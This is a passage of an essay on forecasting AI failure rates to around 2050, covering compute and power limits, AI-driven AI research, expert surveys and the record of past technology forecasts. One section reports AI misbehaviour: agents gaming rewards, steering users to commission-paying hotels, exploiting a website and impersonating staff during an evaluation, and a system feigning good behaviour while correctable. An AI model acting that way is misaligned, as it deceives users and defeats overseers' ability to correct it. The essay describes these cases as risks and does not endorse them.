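| Deaths per airline boarding, worldwide | 1 in 350,000 (1968–1977) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–2022) | 9 years | 0.7% |
| Word errors on the Switchboard test | 19.3% (2000) | 4.3% (2021) | 10 years | 0.8% |
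| US road deaths per 100 million miles | 5.5 (1966) | 1.25 (2020s) | 28 years | 2.7% |
| Late arrivals of US domestic flights | About 20% (late 1980s) | About 20% (2020s) | No clear fall | 5% |

The Switchboard record supports the claim that the fixed-test failure rate will keep falling for decades. It is weaker evidence about the in-use rate, because the same systems did much worse for children and people with certain accents. The aviation and road records measure real use, and they show that serious failures can become much rarer over half a century when companies, governments and the public all want that.

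None of these technologies improved nearly as fast as AI agents seem to be improving now. If METR is right that the length of tasks agents can complete grows at the same pace at every level of reliability, agents' failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls tenfold about once a year. At aviation's pace, a tenfold drop takes 30 years. Either AI is very different from these older technologies or its progress will slow a great deal, and the historical base rate can't show which.

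The base rate is also too optimistic because of survivorship. People keep using and measuring technologies that become reliable, and they tend to abandon the ones that don't. For example, nobody collected another fifty years of safety data on passenger airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Suppose that four of ten new technologies become much more reliable, and that those four survive along with one of the other six. Someone who later looks at the five survivors will see that four improved and put the chance of improvement at 80%, when it was 40% at the start.

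The same selection is already happening with self-driving cars. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but couldn't calculate a crash rate, because Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage. The industry's only long series of crash rates therefore comes from a company that had a good record and so had good reason to publish it.

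Technologies that survived are a fair comparison for a forecast about whatever AI products people still use in 2046, because those products will be survivors too. A forecast that a particular product of 2026, such as an agent that shops on its own, will become reliable should be based on the record of all the technologies people once hoped would improve, including the ones they gave up on.

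## How far can AI progress be projected over 20 to 30 years?

Extending a trend line predicts AI progress fairly well for a year or two but fails over 25 years. In METR's tests, the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, and more recently about every 3.6 months. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become if each pace continued.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Gap between the two |
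|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3-fold |
| 5 | 380 times | 100,000 times | 270-fold |
| 10 | 140,000 times | 11 billion times | 75,000-fold |
| 25 | About 10¹³ times | About 10²⁵ times | More than a trillion-fold |

There are 43 doublings in 25 years at the slower pace and 83 at the faster one, so a small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in the projection. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, the 25-year result would be about 190 times smaller.

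Neither long forecast is realistic. The best agents' 50% horizon is now roughly 40 hours. At the slower pace, it would reach 160 billion working years by late 2051, which is more than 40 years of work for everyone who now has a job. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, a half-hour errand would then fail about once in 900 trillion attempts. If agents ran 100 billion such errands a day, there would be about one failure worldwide every 25 years.

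The trend has to break long before that, and METR may become unable to measure it even sooner. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A forecaster therefore needs to know what drives the growth and when each input will run short.

### Chips, electricity and money

Computing power is the best-documented input to AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI sees no compelling reason for this growth to stop before 2030, when training the largest models would take about 1,000 times as much compute as training the leading models of 2025.

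Part of that growth can't last, however. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, which is possible because a single large training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Epoch AI expects that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, one run will need every leading AI chip in the world after about five and a half years. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would delay that point by less than a year. From the early 2030s, training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

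The leading developers face a similar limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could increase their combined compute three- to fivefold just by taking a larger share. After the next few years, further scaling "would require an economic transformation", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

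Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands of them in about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time, and investors will want returns from one stage before they pay for the next. On these assumptions, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of 2030.

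The developers' spending doesn't show this slowdown yet. The lead-time estimate started with OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. That pace can't last long either, because another six years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending alone past the output of the world economy, now about $120 trillion a year.

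Hutcheson concludes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's expansion, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. Revenue has been rising fast enough to attract investors. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for.

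Electricity is a harder problem, because power stations and grid connections take years to plan. Goldman Sachs warned in October that the American grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). One projection has American AI data centres growing from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030 (cited in Horton, 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*). Another five years at that pace would bring them to 500 gigawatts, which is more electricity than all American customers now buy. By 2040 they would need more than the whole world now generates. More efficient chips help, and Epoch AI expects the power demand of frontier AI to grow only about half as fast as training compute, but this delays the limit by some years rather than removing it.

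*Slowdown After 2028* argues from these limits that funding can't keep growing at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. At four- to fivefold a year, this decade's increase is at least a millionfold. With the scaling exponent of 0.1 used earlier, that increase cuts the part of the loss that more compute can remove to a quarter. In that slower scenario, the next fourfold cut would take about twenty years instead of ten.

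The failure rates users experience also depend on how much compute is available to answer their questions. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A company short of chips has to choose between serving more people and spending more computation on each answer. Customers who pay for the extra reasoning and checking that lower error rates might get them before free users do.

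### Data and ideas

Training datasets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects high-quality human text to become scarce. It thinks developers can get around the shortage by training on images, video and model-generated data. Generated data is especially useful for reasoning, because a program can check the solutions and discard those that fail. It's less useful for facts, because a model that has no record of a shop can't learn its opening hours from generated text. Developers may therefore find it easier to remove mistakes in arithmetic than mistakes about obscure facts.

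New ideas are the hardest input to project because nobody can predict when they will be discovered. In 2024, reasoning models brought breakthroughs on several benchmarks that simple extrapolation would have missed. Epoch AI acknowledges this as a difficulty for its own approach, though it notes that many researchers had foreseen the need for something like these models.

Ideas also depend partly on compute, because researchers need it to test them and some methods bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose the gains that come from applying such methods at ever larger scales. Davidson thinks this effect is small,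 because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't change much in that time.

Epoch AI doesn't try to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, or even whether it will by 2030. It lists reliability among the weaknesses that might persist, and describes the improvement with scale so far as incremental.

### AI systems that do AI research

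If AI systems can find new training methods, progress may no longer depend on how many researchers a company can hire. This could break any of the trends above, and there is now some evidence that it has started.

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

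The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

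Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR also reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR took no payment and disclosed where the redactions were, so its conclusion deserves weight, although it is one group's judgement of one company over one year.

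A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If compute grows at its usual rate, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

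pace of efficiency gains = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute stays the same, making AI progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Both estimates are rough, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

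A forecast for 2046 depends heavily on whether the acceleration happens once or repeats. If progress stays at twice the old pace, the next 25 years will bring 50 years of progress at the old pace. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the next five years alone will bring 62 years' worth. Better AI speeds up the search for ideas, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Cotra notes that AI's contribution would therefore have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

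The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the acceleration to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before METR's assessment, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

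These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Several simple extrapolations support them, with dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. However, the group says that METR's assessment influenced it more than any other source, so its forecast does not independently confirm METR's findings. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November below 4%. Because the model missed by so much in three months, it can't support narrow upper or lower limits on AI progress over the next 25 years.

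### How fast can people and institutions change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's forecast is very different from the AI Futures Project's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless governments reformed them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where safety is critical.

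Slow institutional change affects some consumer AI products more than others. A chatbot company can release a new model without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. An agent that disputes a bill or moves a pension depends on banks, insurers and government offices, so its failures may continue until their websites and rules change. Slow adoption could also keep failures down if institutions refuse to connect agents to important systems until the agents have a good record.

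The two groups also disagree about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. METR's estimate supports neither side because it covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the main finding significant but says it may not apply to more complex real-world work.

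In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. This is good evidence that models fall short of that standard now, but weak evidence that they still will in 2046. METR's staff rated models clearly below their standard for designing tests in 2025, but borderline above it a year later.

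### What long-range surveys asked

In an October 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the forecast does not account for wars or bans.

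The 2047 date depends heavily on when researchers are asked and how the question is worded. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060. In the 2023 survey, the team also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, but the answer was 2116. The change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, more than twice the 20 to 30 years considered here.

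Another question in that survey was more closely related to reliability. About 69% of the researchers thought it likely or very likely that the leading AI systems of 2043 would often behave in ways that surprise people. Some of those surprises could be good, but the result suggests that most of the researchers did not expect these systems to be predictable.

Other long-range surveys concern AI's effects. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center asked experts and the public in the United States about AI's impact on the country over the next 20 years, and 56% of the experts and 17% of the public thought a positive impact was likely. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of several hundred experts. The median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" such as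 electricity. Electricity transformed the world while causing fires and power cuts, so a forecast of great impact is compatible with almost any failure rate. All three surveys predate the evidence of acceleration from 2026.

### Four scenarios for 2051

A few scenarios with explicit assumptions are more useful than a single trend line. Suppose a consumer product now fails on 5% of a fixed set of everyday requests. Better AI could eventually prevent the failures on 4% of the requests, but the other 1% would still fail because of ambiguous wording, outdated websites and similar causes. The halving times in the table are invented for illustration.

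| Scenario | How fast the avoidable failures halve | Avoidable failures in late 2051 | All failures in late 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling slows after 2030 | Every 2 years until 2030, then every 10 | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| Steady progress | Every 2 years throughout | 0.0007% | 1.0% |
| AI takes over AI research | Every few months | Almost none | 1.0% or less |
| Long pause from late 2027 | Every 2 years until the pause, then every 7.5 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

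The avoidable failure rate in the second row differs from those in the first and last rows by a factor of more than 300, but the total failure rates are almost the same. For simple requests, a forecaster may therefore learn more from studying what causes the last 1% of failures than how fast AI will improve. If the floor is 0.01% instead, the speed of progress matters a great deal.

If scaling slows, AI becomes an ordinary mature technology, much as speech recognition did. Companies compete on price and on fixing known faults, and people learn what the products can't do. The mix of tasks people use AI for would probably stabilize, so the failure rate they experience would be closer to the rate on fixed tests than it is now.

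If progress is steady, agents would be able to handle projects that take months or years, and users would give them that work. Failures on today's errands could become extremely rare while a large share of the new projects failed. One failed project might cost its owner more than a lifetime of failed errands, such as orders for the wrong jacket.

*AI takes over AI research.* Lifland and colleagues expect this scenario unless someone intervenes. Systems far more capable than people could lower even the 1% floor. They might infer what an ambiguous request means, or notice that a government website is out of date and call the office to check. Consumer AI might also disappear as a product category if AI systems ran most of the economy and few people had to ask for anything. The estimate of 1% or less assumes that the systems do what their users want.

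*A long pause or ban.* Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The effect on consumers would depend on what governments prohibited. If they banned only the training of more capable models, companies could still add searches, checks and better software around existing ones. Companies would also stop replacing the model every few months, so their fixes would accumulate as they do in Duane's and Crow's formula. With the improvement rate and growth in use from the earlier example, failures would halve every seven or eight years, which is the basis for the table's figure. If the ban also covered retraining, models would depend on search for every event after their training cut-off. If governments banned agents, the statistics would no longer include agents' failures.

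These scenarios can also follow one another. A pause might begin in 2028 and end in 2038, and a shortage of electricity might last only until companies built enough power stations. Forecasts for 2046 and 2056 could therefore be very different, even with the same assumptions about the technology.

### Capable systems that fail their users

A system can be very good at reaching its goals and still fail the person using it, because its goals may differ from that person's. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, which may not be the behaviour the developers wanted.

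If developers reward a travel agent program for completed bookings, it may learn to pursue bookings rather than trips that suit the traveller. While the program is weak, the difference hardly matters, because it can only complete a booking by finding a trip the traveller likes. A more capable program could also choose fares the traveller can't cancel, or describe a poor hotel persuasively. Greater capability would then increase completed bookings while making holidays worse.

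A company can also give its AI the wrong aim. Suppose an agent completes 99.9% of its bookings, but in one case out of ten it picks a worse hotel because that hotel pays the agent's maker a commission. The company would record a failure rate of 0.1%. By the traveller's standard the rate would be about 10%, although most travellers would never find out that they could have had a better room.

Current agents already do things nobody asked for. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during another organisation's alignment evaluation, AI agents looked for ways to exploit its website and impersonated staff. They did not access private data. Less capable agents could not have tried this, and on some benchmarks the same persistence and inventiveness would have earned them a higher score.

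Lifland and colleagues believe that AI companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the aims its developers intend. If such a system trained its successors, they might inherit its faults, and people would find those faults harder to detect with each generation. A system with aims of its own would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, so twenty years of very few failures would be weak evidence of how it would behave once people could no longer correct it.

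## How accurate have 20- to 30-year technology forecasts been?

Many technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s can now be checked. Researchers who scored collections of them report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how they defined success, as it does with the failure rates of chatbots.

### Military technology in 2020

The best result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two US Army research managers. They searched works published between 1990 and 2000 for forecasts about 2020 and chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They dropped statements too vague to assess and removed caveats such as "if research goes well". That left 81 claims, one of which was that swarms of armed drones would be able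 to destroy many ground targets.

Ten senior Army scientists rated the claims in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A claim was entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling the technology, or someone was using it even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti's later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), gives an accuracy of 76% or better, depending on the definition.

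Forecasts about information technology did much better than those about physical technology. The 38 claims about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Claims about weapons aimed at visible targets did worst, at 0.50, partly because the sources contradicted one another. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted that no such gun would be available, so at least one had to be wrong.

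The fact that consumer AI is information technology is less encouraging than it seems, because Kott and Perconti's standard is whether a technology exists, and a technology can exist for decades without working dependably. By this standard, a 1996 prediction that software would shop on people's behalf by 2026 would be entirely true even if the software often ordered the wrong size.

The score also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. A set of 1996 forecasts about home computers could be 76% right without mentioning anything like a chatbot.

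### Stricter scoring, lower scores

Fye and colleagues (2013), whose results Kott and Perconti summarise, found that only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of 11 years or more, compared with 38% or 39% at shorter ones. They counted a forecast as a success only if the error in its predicted year was within 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. If someone had predicted in 1995 that laser-guided tank shells would arrive in 2020, and they arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as entirely true, but Fye and colleagues would score it as a failure because 2005 falls outside their window of mid-2012 to mid-2027. The forecasts they counted as failures therefore include some that were too cautious, as well as forecasts of things that never happened.

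The most famous such forecasts are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average was at least the second-best rating, "Okay". *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

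Albright found the same divide between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. He suggests that computing was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. By that reasoning, a forecast that AI will become cheaper is safer than one about how often it will fail in use, because nobody has long-term data on that failure rate.

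Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that they expected about 90% to 95% to come true, twice the share that did. He acknowledges other possible readings but thinks Kahn and Wiener were overconfident under those too.

| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
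|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | The technology exists by 2020 | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care, 30 years ahead | The event happens, or fails to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Albright | 100 on technical innovations, 33 years ahead | Judges rate it "Okay" or better on average | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 years or more ahead | The event happens close to the predicted year | 14% |

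The mental health study covers only 18 forecasts, too few to add much evidence. The margin of error on its 72% figure is about 21 points either way.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Luke Muehlhauser also looked for broader lessons, on behalf of a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasts. He had commissioned a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' study from the same researchers. Mullins (2018) registered the plan for this follow-up in advance and concentrated on long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser found those results hard to learn from too.

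Many forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser takes his examples from Mullins' data. One forecaster predicted in 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual concentration that year was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high. In 1964 another forecaster predicted that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Nobody can say whether that came true, because the forecaster didn't say how often a reliable weather forecast would be right. The forecast "AI will be reliable by 2046" is too vague for the same reason.

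Most of the forecasts also lacked probabilities, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were as confident as they should have been. If half of someone's predictions come true, 50% confidence was exactly right and 90% was far too high.

Finally, most of the studies had no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend. A forecaster can get a perfect record by making only easy predictions, but that record would reveal almost nothing about their skill. For example, it is almost certain that the best AI system of 2046 will make fewer errors than today's best on a 2026 benchmark. Kott and Perconti's 76% has this problem, since nobody knows how many of the 81 claims a well-read officer would have thought obvious in 1996.

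### Is being right half the time good?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions, which avoids the common habit of remembering only successful forecasters. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

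| Author | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky argues that getting about half of such specific predictions right is respectable, especially for writers who seem to have put little work into them. He thinks current AI forecasts deserve more trust because the forecasters gather evidence, state probabilities and practise calibration.

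Karnofsky's argument is a reasonable reply to people who think long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it gives less support to any particular forecast. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average horizon. The table also leaves out 69 ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting them as wrong would lower the three authors' combined success rate from 44% to 37%. Karnofsky accepts that there is no benchmark for a good score and that others may judge the same record differently. Dan Luu, who scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, considers their record quite bad.

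Karnofsky also reports on a large set of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil mostly expected developments too early, while AI forecasters in 2026 have been expecting them too late.

### Twenty-five years of world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran one of the few long-range studies with both probabilities and baselines. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that it had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national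 borders.

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters. At 10 and 25 years, they also beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change anywhere and one that gave every country the average rate of change, which the researchers calculated with hindsight. When specialists called an event more likely than not, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But on borders, specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell with longer forecasts about 2.5 times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons.

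Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, but only on some subjects, and a forecaster may not know in advance which ones. Tetlock and colleagues warn against sweeping conclusions because the samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose subjects that change slowly. Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years, while AI is changing far faster.

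Two of their findings are still useful for AI. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, where much of the disagreement between forecasters seemed to be noise. And people raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening at least once in 25 years is

1 − (1 − f)⁵

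If f is 10%, the formula gives 41%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave it a lower chance over the longer periods than the formula implies. Someone who thinks a long pause in AI development has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period should therefore treat a pause before 2051 as a serious possibility.

### Predicted dates for human-level AI

AI researchers have been predicting machines as capable as people for more than sixty years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The newer predictions resembled the old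 ones that had already failed.

A horizon of about twenty years is convenient for a forecaster because it's close enough to be interesting and far enough away that few people will come back to check. The pattern suggests that the forecasters had little evidence about the date. It doesn't show that the newer dates were wrong, because if the event ever happens, a twenty-year prediction made twenty years earlier will have been right.

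### Forecasts overtaken within months

Recent AI forecasts are more precise, and several have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote that this forecast was much too conservative. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

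METR's November results suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, which is at the upper end of Cotra's original range and well below her revised guess. Her January forecast was therefore not a bad one. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one result in five to fall above such a range, and the gap between 24 and 40 hours is less than three months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The comparison is rough, because the uncertainty is large and METR has changed its tasks since her forecasts.

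A second forecast missed by more. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measured how well models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the 50% horizon for such answers could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested that model in September and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so the 2028 milestone arrived more than a year early.

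All three estimates are above 7 minutes, but the exact figure is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves too few hard tasks. A direct fit to the short-answer tests gives 2.5 hours. Excluding the benchmarks Astra had almost mastered gives about 9 minutes. The researchers' preferred method, which adds ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumes Astra would fail them all, gives 19 minutes.

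Other forecasters were similarly surprised. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold a year. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company would value an AI above all its human programmers. Within three months, it moved one member's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR assessed Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

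### What the errors teach

Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly. If they can guess which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. That is a good reason for forecasts of the next year or two to give more weight to the recent pace of progress than to the slower average since 2019.

However, these errors are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. The forecasters read the same METR chart and one another's posts, so a single surprise, the faster growth in time horizons, could have caused most of the errors. A panel of nine models that is worth only two independent votes has the same problem.

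The count is also misleading because forecasts that were too cautious can be proved wrong sooner than those that were too optimistic. If AI reaches a milestone in 2026 that was forecast for 2028, the error is already visible, but a forecast that was too optimistic can't be proved wrong until 2028. In the first years after a batch of forecasts, nearly all the visible errors will therefore be underestimates of progress, even if the forecasters erred equally often in both directions. The same will be true of forecasts for 2046.

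Some forecasts that have come due erred in the other direction. Cotra overestimated end-of-2025 scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast, though she greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Underestimates of capability also don't imply that forecasts of reliability are too cautious. The *Think Fast* milestone was for 50% success. At 80% success, Astra's horizon was only one or two minutes, and even the top of the margin of error was below 7 minutes, so a prediction of 7 minutes at 80% would not yet have come true. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts an even wider gap by the end of 2026. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it expects AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

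Forecasts of when products will become dependable have often been too optimistic, including Ford's and Tesla's forecasts for driverless cars. Both companies had cars that could drive themselves much of the time, but removing the rare failures took far longer than they had planned.

The direction of forecasting errors can change over decades. Simon's forecast and many others from the early years of AI were too optimistic, but pushing every date back in response would have made the mistakes of 2026 larger. Bringing every date forward now could be just as wrong if chips or electricity run short.

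Very long trends can change pace too. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, traced the power of direct-fire weapons, from bows to tanks, over 700 years. His measure is roughly the energy a weapon can direct at its target each second, relative to its weight. It doubled about every 60 years for five centuries, with no sign of a coming change, and then about every 15 years from the 1830s. A forecaster in the 1830s who extended the old trend by 30 years would have expected weapons to become 1.4 times as powerful, but they became about four times as powerful.

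## How can the forecast be written so that it can be checked?

Nobody could check in 2051 whether the forecast "AI will make far fewer mistakes in 25 years" had come true. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say for certain whether the event happened? Even a clairvoyant who had watched every conversation of 2051 would need to know which AI the forecaster meant, what counts as a mistake and how many fewer is "far fewer".

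The example below answers those questions for one kind of product in one country. All its failure rates and probabilities are illustrative, including the starting rate of 5%.

### Replacing the vague words

"AI" needs a definition that will outlast today's products. A brand name such as ChatGPT may mean nothing in 2051, and "large language model" may describe a method nobody uses. It's safer to define the product by what it does, as a service that takes requests in ordinary language from the public and answers them with software. If the forecast covers the five services that people use most at the time, weighted by use, nobody can pick a favorable one afterwards.

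The forecast also needs a price limit, since an expensive service for professionals is weak evidence of what most people get. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* recommends adjusting prices for inflation when a question looks ten or more years ahead. With 2% annual inflation, an unadjusted limit of £20 a month in 2051 would cover only services costing about £12 or less in today's money.

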